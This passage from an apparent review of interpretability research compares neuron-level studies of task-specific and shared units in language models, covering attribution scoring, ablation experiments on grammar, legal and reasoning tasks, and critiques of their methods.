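Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga could use their 22 rankings from a single model to calculate how far the neurons for part-of-speech agree with those for sentiment, topic or inference, but they do not report this comparison. For one task, paraphrase detection, they tested whether neurons chosen with one prompt also worked with others. The neurons worked nearly as well when the instructions or worked examples changed, but much less well when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b".

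Wang and colleagues had found that changing the label words hardly affected RoBERTa's rankings. The difference probably comes from how neurons are scored. A neuron's activation doesn't depend on which answer word is being considered, but its slope measures the effect on one particular word. In the paraphrase task, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for "yes" and "no". This is expected if the two words share nearly all the probability, because an increase in one then almost always means a decrease in the other.

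Any overlap between tasks would be hard to interpret because the tasks have different kinds of answers. The part-of-speech, news topic and inference questions all have letters as answers, while the film-review question asks whether a film is "good" or "bad". The neurons for part-of-speech might well match those for news topics better than those for film reviews because both sets push the model towards a letter. A fair comparison would give all the tasks the same answer words, as Wang and colleagues did.

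## Neurons shared by seven applied tasks in open models

Wang and colleagues found that the RoBERTa neurons that best predicted a task's labels mattered more for tasks of the same type than for others, but they did not count the neurons that matter to every task. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted those neurons in seven much larger open-weight models.

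Three of the seven tasks are legal because the main aim was to find neurons specific to law. LexEval covers Chinese law, LEXam consists of Swiss university law exam questions in English and German, and the selected part of LexGLUE concerns US court decisions. The other tasks are GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions), PIQA (which of two methods would work for an everyday physical job) and WMT19 (translation). The model writes out its answer for mathematics and translation, and picks from a list of options for the other five.

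### Activation times gradient

To score a unit, Onami and colleagues ran the model on a training question and multiplied the unit's activation h by the gradient of P, the probability of the correct answer:

score = h × ∂P/∂h

If P is linear in h, the score equals the amount P would fall if h were set to zero. For example, a hypothetical unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.1, so setting its activation to zero should lower the probability of the right answer by ten percentage points. The researchers averaged each unit's scores over a task's training questions and selected the 0.5% of units with the highest averages.

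Saki Norouzi and colleagues computed attribution scores for Llama 3 by raising each value from zero in ten steps. A single step takes much less compute, but it can give a misleading score when the relation between h and P is curved. Suppose a unit raises P from 0.3 to 0.99, and most of that rise happens well before h reaches its actual value. The slope at the actual value is then nearly zero, so the unit scores close to zero even though the model depends heavily on it.

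Measuring against zero can also give a high score on every task to a unit that carries no information about the input. If a unit's activation is 5 on every input, the later layers have been trained with that constant and may work badly without it. Replacing activations with their averages, as Wang and colleagues did when they pruned RoBERTa, would leave this unit's activation at 5.

Many of the selected units are not feed-forward neurons, because Onami and colleagues also scored the queries, keys and values of the attention blocks, which determine what information moves between token positions. The top 0.5% in Llama 3.1 8B is 5,570 units, which implies a total of about 1.11 million, but the model has only 458,752 feed-forward neurons. The total fits exactly if they scored every query, key and value output and counted each feed-forward neuron twice, once for each of the two weighted sums it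 multiplies. The high-scoring units in Llama are concentrated in the queries and keys, so the results for that model are only partly about neurons.

### How many units all seven tasks share

Onami and colleagues call a unit "shared" if it is in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. The last column of the table describes what happened to the other tasks when the researchers set one task's top units to zero.

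| Model | Top 0.5% | Shared by all seven | Shared (%) | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0 | mostly small |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6 | nearly all collapse |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7 | nearly all collapse |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3 | mostly small |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0 | mostly small |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6 | collapse, with two exceptions |
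| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9 | collapse, with one exception |

If the seven sets were random, a given unit would be in all of them with probability 0.005⁷, so even one shared unit among a million would be extremely unlikely. This baseline is easy to exceed, though, because the score includes the activation as a factor. Units with large activations on any text will therefore tend to rank high for every task.

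Some of GPT-OSS-20B's tasks may share units even though no unit is in all seven sets. A single unusual task can reduce the count to zero, and this model's PIQA set overlaps with almost none of the others. GPT-OSS-20B also has 32 alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") in each layer, with about 2.2 million neurons in total. The top 0.5% contains 1,305 units, which implies that the researchers scored only about 261,000, so they either left out most of the neurons or merged neurons from different experts.

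### Suppressing one task's units and testing another

Zeroing a task's own top units brought accuracy on that task close to zero in nearly every case. Zeroing the same number of random units reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy began to fall at between 10 and 100 zeroed units in Gemma 3 and Llama, between 100 and 1,000 in the Qwen models, and around 1,000 in Gemma 4 and Olmo.

Performance on the *other* tasks varied far more. It mostly changed little in Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. In both Qwen models, it collapsed on nearly every task, whichever task the units came from. The results were similar in Olmo and Llama, except that the units for mathematics harmed only mathematics. In Olmo, the units for LexGLUE also harmed little besides LexGLUE.

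The number of shared units doesn't explain this difference. Gemma 3 has more than twice Qwen3-8B's proportion of shared units, yet zeroing one task's set in it harms the other tasks much less. Each time the researchers zeroed one task's set in Gemma 3, they also zeroed 1,310 units in the top 0.5% for PIQA, with little harm to PIQA performance. Overlap between top sets is therefore poor evidence of which units the model depends on. A unit can score highly on every task without being necessary for all of them, perhaps because other units can make up for its loss.

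Specificity also depends on the cut-off. When Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of neurons, scores on all tasks dropped to nearly zero. With the top 0.3%, zeroing a task's neurons harmed that task alone in only scattered cases, such as PIQA in both Qwen models and translation in Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Olmo. They chose 0.5% because task-specific neurons were clearest there. This way of choosing favours finding task-specific neurons, and testing a new set of tasks would show whether 0.5% is still a good cut-off.

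### What remains after removing the shared units

The researchers then removed the shared units from every task's list and zeroed only the rest. All seven models now gave broadly the same result, with accuracy falling on the task whose units were zeroed and staying largely unchanged on the others.

In Qwen3-8B, this meant zeroing 5,213 units and sparing 316, about 0.03% of the units scored. Sparing them prevented a near-total collapse on the other tasks. The two experiments differ only in whether those 316 units were zeroed, which is good evidence that a small group of units accounts for most of the damage that zeroing one task's units does to other tasks in that model.

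The evidence would be stronger with a control that spared 316 other high-scoring units. The shared units may be among the highest scorers on each list, in which case sparing any high scorers might have helped nearly as much. Onami and colleagues also don't report what happens when only the shared units are set to zero, so the collapse may depend on losing thousands of other units as well.

"Task-specific" is a loose term here too. The researchers removed only units that were on all seven lists, so a unit on six of them still counted as task-specific.

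Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, found a similar division using only feed-forward neurons. They tested Baichuan 2 and two versions of Llama 2 on four tasks: classifying names, finding phrases such as noun phrases, judging sentiment, and common-sense reasoning. For each task they selected 100 neurons that help and 100 that hinder. Neurons selected for all four tasks affected all four, while the rest mainly affected the task they were selected for. Phrase-finding is a grammatical task, so some neurons in these models matter to both grammar and sentiment. But Li and colleagues used only five examples per task to select the neurons, so it is uncertain which neurons belong in each set.

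An earlier search, by Song, He and colleagues in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (2024), used gradients at a few special tokens, such as separators in the prompt, on the assumption that task information is concentrated there. According to *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), inhibiting or amplifying these neurons considerably changed performance on their task and interfered little with unrelated tasks. The results of Onami and colleagues suggest why studies might disagree about such interference. A selection method that happens to leave out a few hundred shared neurons will find task-specific ones, while a method that includes them may find that performance on every task collapses.

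### What the three legal tasks share

In five of the seven models, the top sets for the three legal tasks overlapped more than those for most pairs of tasks. In Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, zeroing the units for one legal task also tended to lower accuracy on the other two, though Onami and colleagues call this tendency weak. The three tasks come from different countries and cover three languages, so the shared units are unlikely to store particular laws or the vocabulary of one language. The researchers suggest that these units contribute to legal reasoning across jurisdictions.

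But the legal sets also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense in four of the models. All five tasks are multiple-choice, so the shared units could encode something about law, something about reasoning, or how to answer a question with listed options. GPT-OSS is a partial counterexample to the last explanation, because its legal units overlapped with those for mathematics, where the model writes out its working.

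Varying the subject while keeping the answer format fixed would distinguish between these explanations. For example, one could add multiple-choice questions about cookery and test whether the legal tasks still had more in common with one another than with cookery. Open-ended legal questions would also help, but the researchers left them out because there is no agreed way to mark them.

### Scores far below guessing

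The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect answer format. PIQA offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracy on PIQA and the Swiss exam questions for the unaltered model, the model with the task's top units set to zero, and the model with the same number of random units set to zero.

| Model | PIQA, unaltered (%) | PIQA, top units (%) | PIQA, random (%) | LEXam, unaltered (%) | LEXam, top units (%) | LEXam, random (%) |
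|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5 | 0.8 | 84.1 | 24.0 | 4.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.4 | 1.4 | 82.2 | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 1.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 73.3 | 2.3 | 74.4 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

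A model that had lost its physical common sense but could still choose an option would score about 50% on PIQA, not zero. To score zero, it would have to identify the right answer to every question and pick the other option. More likely, the altered models stopped producing answers that the scoring program recognised. Whether they also lost their common sense can't be determined from these scores.

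Some of the unaltered models seem to have had the same problem. Gemma 4 scored 0.8% on PIQA and 2.4% on the Chinese legal questions, and GPT-OSS scored 5.0% on MedQA. These models are far more capable than that, so their answers were probably cut off or in a form the program didn't accept.

Zeroing random units changed accuracy by more than ten points in 20 of the 49 combinations of model and task, and in 13 of those accuracy rose. Onami and colleagues write that it leaves performance almost the same, which is true of Qwen3-14B but not of the seven models as a whole. Qwen3-8B's score on the Swiss exam questions tripled. Disabling random units is very unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of Swiss law, but it could easily have changed how the model formatted its answers. Because the control is this unstable, a change of ten or twenty points after zeroing a chosen set of units is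 weak evidence about what those units do.

The low baselines weaken the claim of specificity most. In two of the three models where other tasks kept their accuracy, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, several of those tasks had near-zero accuracy before the intervention. Gemma 4 scored 0.8% on PIQA, so suppressing its translation units could not visibly lower that score. Gemma 3 is better evidence because it started with at least 28% on all seven tasks.

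The problem may begin with how the units are chosen. P is the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. If the correct answer is the letter B, any unit that makes the model more likely to reply with a letter raises P and gets a good score, even if it raises the probabilities of A, C and D by just as much. Li and colleagues identify this flaw in earlier attribution methods and avoid it by using the probability of the correct letter relative to the other options. They also shuffle the options and combine the scores from three versions of each question. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* also describes a method called QRNCA, which instead removes neurons associated with option letters and other generic tokens.

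### What the shared units might do

Onami and colleagues suggest that the shared units play a general role across all the tasks, but they did not test what that role is. Li and colleagues did not test the role of their common neurons either. The existing experiments only hint at whether these units encode features of language such as part-of-speech.

A unit that marks nouns or verbs could well matter to law, medicine and translation. It would have to work in several languages to be on all seven lists, since LexEval is in Chinese and the translation task is multilingual. The 2,055 shared units in Llama 3.1 8B could be compared with the Wasserstein neurons, which affect grammar in the same model, but neither research group did this. The overlap could be small, because many of Llama's highest-scoring units are attention queries and keys.

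Option letters can't fully explain the units shared by all seven tasks, because mathematics and translation don't use them. The shared units might still help with broader aspects of format, such as starting a reply or following instructions. The common neurons that Li and colleagues found are harder to explain by letters, even though all four of their tasks were multiple-choice, because their score gives no credit to a neuron that raises all the options equally. These common neurons could still help the model match its chosen answer to the right letter, which every multiple-choice task requires.

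The shared units could also keep the model's computation working without representing anything about language or the task. The unit with a constant activation of 5 would be an example. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found what seem to be such units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero one after another until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took five units in Llama 3 8B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11 to about 1.5 million.

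In a 70-billion-parameter model, setting two critical units to zero still left a 46% probability of answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Setting the third to zero as well reduced it to 0.0005%. The researchers found the same units with nearly any text of more than ten tokens, as one would expect if the model needs them regardless of subject. Most were in the part of the feed-forward layer that produces its output, so they may be dimensions of that output rather than neurons.

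If the 316 units in Qwen3-8B include a few such units, that would explain why sparing the 316 made so much difference. But Qin and colleagues did not select units by task or study Qwen3, and no one has reported whether any of their critical units are also shared units as Onami and colleagues define them.

Suppressing only the shared units and reading the model's output would help to decide between these explanations. Nonsense on every prompt would point to upkeep, fluent text that never gives an answer would point to format, and intelligible text full of errors in agreement or word order would point to grammar. BLiMP and TSE would measure the damage to grammar separately from format, because they require no written answer and a model that had lost only the ability to format one could still pass.

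Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages, instead of zeros, would show how much of the damage comes from losing information and how much from removing the average activation. Selecting neurons by comparing pairs of closely matched inputs, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does for 46 tasks, can cancel the effect of format.

### Overlap among the most active neurons

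Two other 2026 studies counted shared neurons by how active they are, without testing whether those neurons contribute to the answer. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) aimed to run language models on small devices by loading only the neurons a task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, it summed each feed-forward neuron's absolute activation over all tokens and selected the top 40% in every layer.

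To measure agreement within a task, they divided its prompts into ten groups of ten and compared the groups' top sets. The average overlap ranged from 58.6% for physical common sense (PIQA) to 69.5% for summarising news. Overlap between different tasks, including translation, was only 24 to 26%. They conclude that each task has its own specialised neurons in addition to a common core.

Kabakibo and colleagues don't give their formula for overlap. Two random sets of 40 neurons in a layer of 100 share 16 neurons on average, which is 40% of either set but 25% of the 64 neurons in the two sets combined (the Jaccard index). An overlap of 24 to 26% is therefore what chance would give if they used the Jaccard index, but well below chance if they used the share of either set.

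Either result would be surprising. Some neurons are more active than others on almost any text, so lists based on raw activity should overlap more than random ones. In another comparison of the top 40% for the same three kinds of task, Kabakibo and colleagues also report that 68 to 72% of neurons overlap between tasks, with about 60% common to all three. A different formula can't explain the gap, because an overlap of 68 to 72% of either set equals a Jaccard index of about 52 to 56%, still twice the other figure. They may have removed the common neurons before calculating the lower figure, but they don't say so.

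If the higher figure is right, the neurons show no sign of specialisation, because two different tasks overlap about as much as two groups of prompts for the same task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same-task comparison used groups of ten prompts, which give noisier rankings than the 100 prompts per task used to compare different tasks. But the activity figures from *SelectInfer* can't be used as evidence for task-specific neurons until someone explains the discrepancy. The system performed better when it loaded neurons by activity than when it loaded them at random, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers didn't try loading the translation neurons for a summarising task.

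In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied RoBERTa, found that tasks share many neurons. They ran 15 tasks through Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, and counted a neuron as activated by a task if its average output differed from zero by more than a small threshold. Most neurons were inactive by this standard, but most of those activated by any one task were also activated by others, and some by all 15. The same was true of individual weights, which they selected using gradients, following Song and colleagues.

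They propose that neurons which are always active together form a small number of basic abilities, and that each task draws on a combination of them. These abilities would be a third possibility, besides skills for one type of task and features such as part-of-speech. But they don't identify what any group of neurons does, and the amount of sharing they found depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated. With a low enough threshold, every task would share every neuron.

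A neuron's activity is a weak guide to what it contributes. Le and Li (2026), cited in *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), intervened on neurons that are more active in one language than in others and found almost no effect specific to that language. Two tasks could likewise activate the same neurons but depend on different ones, so the sharing that Wang, Li and colleagues found is compatible with the task-specific damage in Gemma 3.

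## Neuron overlap across forty-six language and reasoning tasks

Comparing pairs of nearly identical inputs removes much of the uncertainty about answer format that affects the seven applied tasks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to compare 67 grammatical phenomena. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues) used them to compare grammar with formal, physical and social reasoning.

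### Units that respond to grammatical errors

BLiMP, the grammar test that Kong and colleagues also used, has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of the 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the sentences through seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They recorded every dimension of the residual stream after every layer, at the last token of each sentence. These dimensions aren't feed-forward neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about neurons.

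For each phenomenon, the researchers compared a dimension's absolute values on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using a t-statistic (the difference between the two averages, divided by its standard error). They selected the 1% of dimensions with the highest t, about 1,300 in Mistral 7B.

When the researchers split the pairs in half and selected dimensions from each half separately, the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap dropped to 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance. Dimensions that always have large or variable values would have turned up in both halves of the control too, so they can't explain the higher overlap in the real pairs.

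### Agreement and the rest of grammar

Different phenomena mostly had different sets of dimensions, except for types of agreement, where the form of one word depends on another. Examples are "the keys are" (subject and verb), "these keys" (determiner and noun) and "Katherine can't help herself" (an anaphor, which refers back to an earlier word). The table shows average overlaps that Kryvosheieva and colleagues report for some of BLiMP's categories.

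| Category | Overlap within the category (%) | Overlap with other categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out words) | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The three kinds of agreement also overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, and with everything else by 6% to 8%. For quantifiers and irregular forms, the linguists' category made no difference to which dimensions the phenomena shared. No dimension in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena; the most widely shared, in Gemma 3 4B, was selected for 52.

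Some of the agreement dimensions may respond to odd sentences in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this by swapping a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The dimensions that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement dimensions by 13.3%. The researchers conclude that the agreement dimensions mainly reflect syntax, but 13.3% is not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement.

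To test whether the models use these dimensions, the researchers set each phenomenon's top 1% to zero and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. The average drop ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where the selected dimensions hardly seem to matter.

The gap between the top-ranked and random dimensions also shrank in two checks. Setting the top 5% to zero lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random dimensions. Replacing the top 1% with an average value instead of zero lowered it by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random dimensions. However, the researchers used one average over all dimensions and layers. That average may be far from a particular dimension's usual value, which could have made replacing random dimensions unusually harmful.

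The experiment tested each set only on its own phenomenon, so it can't show whether agreement dimensions matter outside grammar. Han and colleagues tested this kind of question directly in feed-forward neurons.

### Attribution patching on one pair

Attribution patching estimates how much a neuron contributes to the difference between a model's answers to two inputs. Take the pair "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". Han and colleagues ran the model on both and recorded each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. They then calculated

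score = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

where z is the neuron's activation and L is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. L is a difference of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The result estimates how much L would fall if the neuron's activation on the first sentence were replaced with its activation on the second.

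Making each replacement separately would take more than a million runs per pair in these models. The estimate needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all neurons, but like other gradient estimates, it assumes that L changes linearly.

The following neurons and values are invented.

| What the neuron does | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | ∂L/∂z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
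| Registers a plural subject and affects the verb | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Registers a plural subject without affecting the verb | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents the model from treating "table" as the subject | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Signals that a verb comes next | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first neuron gets a score above zero. The third is necessary for the right answer, but its activation is the same on both inputs. The fourth raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally, so it has no effect on L.

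### Four domains and six models

Han and colleagues scored the neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They divided 46 tasks into four domains, each corresponding to a network of regions in the human brain, though they note that many of these tasks have not been tested in brain studies.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
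| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) / "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 − 129 =" (3) / "130 − 129 =" (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Is a bottle or a brick easier to stack? (brick) / harder to stack? (bottle) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | How does Ali feel after winning? (joyful) / after losing? (sad) |

Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. The researchers used a task for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly on at least 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both right on 25% of them.

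For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest). They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. They then took one task's top neurons and tested the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with the ones they have on the other half of the new task's pair. In the table, "other domains" means the neurons come from the named domain and the test task comes from a different one.

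| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost, same domain (points) | Accuracy lost, other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

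All six models showed the same pattern. The difference in accuracy loss was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. Formal reasoning counts most in the bottom row because it provides 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations of neurons and test. If each domain counted equally, the average same-domain loss would fall from 25.9 points to 19, still far above the loss for other domains.

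These results suggest that neurons specialise in a domain rather than a single task. A neuron that helps the model choose between "stand" and "stands" may also help it choose between "boy" and "boys", but it seems to contribute little to arithmetic. Disturbing the language neurons had less effect outside their own domain than disturbing any other group, whereas it should have harmed all four domains if grammar were a foundation for the other three.

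Tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than expected by chance. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.05%, so an overlap of 3.0% is 60 times chance, although about 94% of each set is unshared.

The language domain also covers only a narrow part of language. Five of its eight tasks test agreement, three of them between determiners and nouns. The others test words such as "any" that need a negative context, category membership (sapphires are gems), and plurals of invented words. None of the eight tests part-of-speech. Because the neurons for different kinds of agreement overlap so much in the smaller models, Han and colleagues may have found neurons for agreement rather than for grammar as a whole.

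### What the pairs cancel

The paired inputs remove the effects of answer format, but also any general processing that both inputs need. "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" have the same parts of speech in the same order. A neuron that marks nouns would have nearly the same activation on both, so it would score close to zero even if the model couldn't choose a verb without it. The last token, like the prompt positions in RoBERTa, is a poor place to find a neuron that marks nouns earlier in the text.

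Replacing activations causes a similar problem in the test on other domains. The inputs "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same structure, so a neuron that responds to structure should have about the same activation on both. Replacing its activation on the first input with its activation on the second changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron for arithmetic. The same is true of "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". The tiny effect of language neurons on other domains is therefore partly a consequence of the method.

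This may also explain why Onami and colleagues found shared units whose suppression ruined performance on nearly every task in some models. Their score can favour units that do the same work on every input, and setting those units to zero removes that work. Han and colleagues used a score that excludes such units and a replacement value that preserves what they do. The two results are compatible because a model could have specialised neurons for each domain and also some general neurons that tests with paired inputs can't detect.

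Pairs could still reveal part-of-speech neurons if they differed in the part of speech expected next. "She wanted the" calls for a noun or an adjective, while "She wanted to" usually calls for a verb. Neurons that scored highly on many such pairs would at least be involved in choosing a part of speech, and researchers could then set them to zero during the other 45 or so tasks.

### Mean ablation, zero ablation and larger sets

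Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with two replacements that do not depend on the pair. Setting the language neurons to zero lowered performance by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on other domains. Replacing their activations with averages lowered it by 6.2 and 0.6 points, respectively.

This answers the objection about replacement, at least for these neurons. Setting them to zero doesn't preserve whatever grammatical information they had, and reasoning performance still hardly dropped. But these are the same neurons as before, chosen by a score that leaves out general processing. The test covered one model, and the researchers compared domains with each other rather than with random neurons.

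The language neurons also stopped looking unusual in this version. Replacing the activations of any domain's neurons with an average or a zero lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Same-domain losses were much smaller too, between 1.5 and 8.5 points. Han and colleagues explain that swapping in an activation from the paired input pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average or a zero mostly removes information. The headline figure of 25.9 points is therefore best read as a measure of how strongly these neurons can steer an answer, and it overstates how much the model would lose without them.

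They also varied the number of neurons. The overlaps in the next table are averages over all six models. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with activations again taken from the paired input and each domain counted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain (%) | Overlap, other domains (%) | Accuracy lost, same domain (points) | Accuracy lost, other domains (points) |
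|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains appears at every cut-off, but specificity is strongest among the few highest-scoring neurons. At the 5% cut-off, tasks from different domains share almost as many neurons as tasks from the same domain. The researchers point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance would produce an overlap of only about 2.6% here. The extra accuracy lost in other domains suggests that many lower-scoring neurons matter to several domains.

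Han and colleagues set 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons to zero and asked it how heat would change a rubber band. When they zeroed the top language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but still correctly answered that the band would pull back less strongly. It wrote well-formed sentences but got the physics wrong when they zeroed the top physical-reasoning neurons instead. This suggests that reasoning doesn't depend on those language neurons, though one answer from one model could easily be unrepresentative.

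### Similar wording and the GPT-2 comparison

Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in wording. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. The neurons might therefore reflect the subject or the template instead of a kind of reasoning.

To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, once by shared neurons and then by several measures of prompt similarity. They compared each grouping with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which used a separate model to represent the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and the others scored between 0.04 and 0.36.

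They also found that two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than their wording would predict, whichever measure of wording is used. But the effect of sharing a domain was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning (0.14 standard deviations) than for the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning seems to account for a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, got both halves of a language pair right 77% of the time, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three kinds of reasoning. It usually failed on the reasoning pairs because it gave the same answer to both halves. The same analysis of GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues argue that GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words, so it should show the same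 domains if meaning alone produced them.

This makes it unlikely that the data and the method alone produce the four domains, but it is weaker evidence against an explanation based on meaning. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that connect a difference between inputs to a difference between answers, and GPT-2 mostly fails to make that connection in the reasoning tasks. Its scores there may be largely noise, and noise would show no domains regardless of what causes them in larger models.

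*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) controlled wording and format more tightly. Six models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a sentence followed a rule shown in ten examples. Some rules came from English, Italian or Japanese, while others, such as always putting "doesn't" in the fifth position, are not used in any human language. The sentences for both kinds of rule used the same vocabulary.

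The researchers applied attribution patching to the output dimensions of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The top 1% of dimensions for two natural rules overlapped significantly more than those for a natural rule and an artificial one. Replacing the natural-rule dimensions with their averages also harmed judgements about natural rules more than replacing the artificial-rule dimensions did, and the reverse was true for artificial rules. Neither vocabulary nor answer format can easily explain these results. They also suggest divisions finer than the four domains, since both kinds of judgement concern the form of a sentence.

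### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) agree in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that grammar and reasoning are partly separate, but they found little evidence of a unified set of components for grammar. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks concern the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five require knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital.

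For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to perform the task. To test one, they ran the model on the original input but gave everything outside the circuit its values from the paired input. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_paired) / (m_full − m_paired)

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer, measured in the test just described, on the paired input, or on the original input. Suppose m is 0.66 when the circuit is tested, −0.7 for the full model on the paired input, and 0.9 for the full model on the original input. The faithfulness is then (0.66 + 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the difference in preference between the two inputs. The researchers used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

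The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two language-form tasks and 0.11 for a language-form task and a reasoning task, a much smaller difference than in the neurons of the larger models. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, since only two of Hanna and colleagues' five language-form tasks test agreement, compared with five of Han and colleagues' eight. The size and type of component also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

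The separation was clearer when the researchers tested how well one task's circuit performs another task. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two language-form tasks and 0.14 between two reasoning tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the groups. Even within a group, a typical circuit recovered only about a tenth of another task's performance. The language-form tasks formed their own cluster when the researchers grouped tasks by these results, and again when they analysed individual output dimensions instead of connections.

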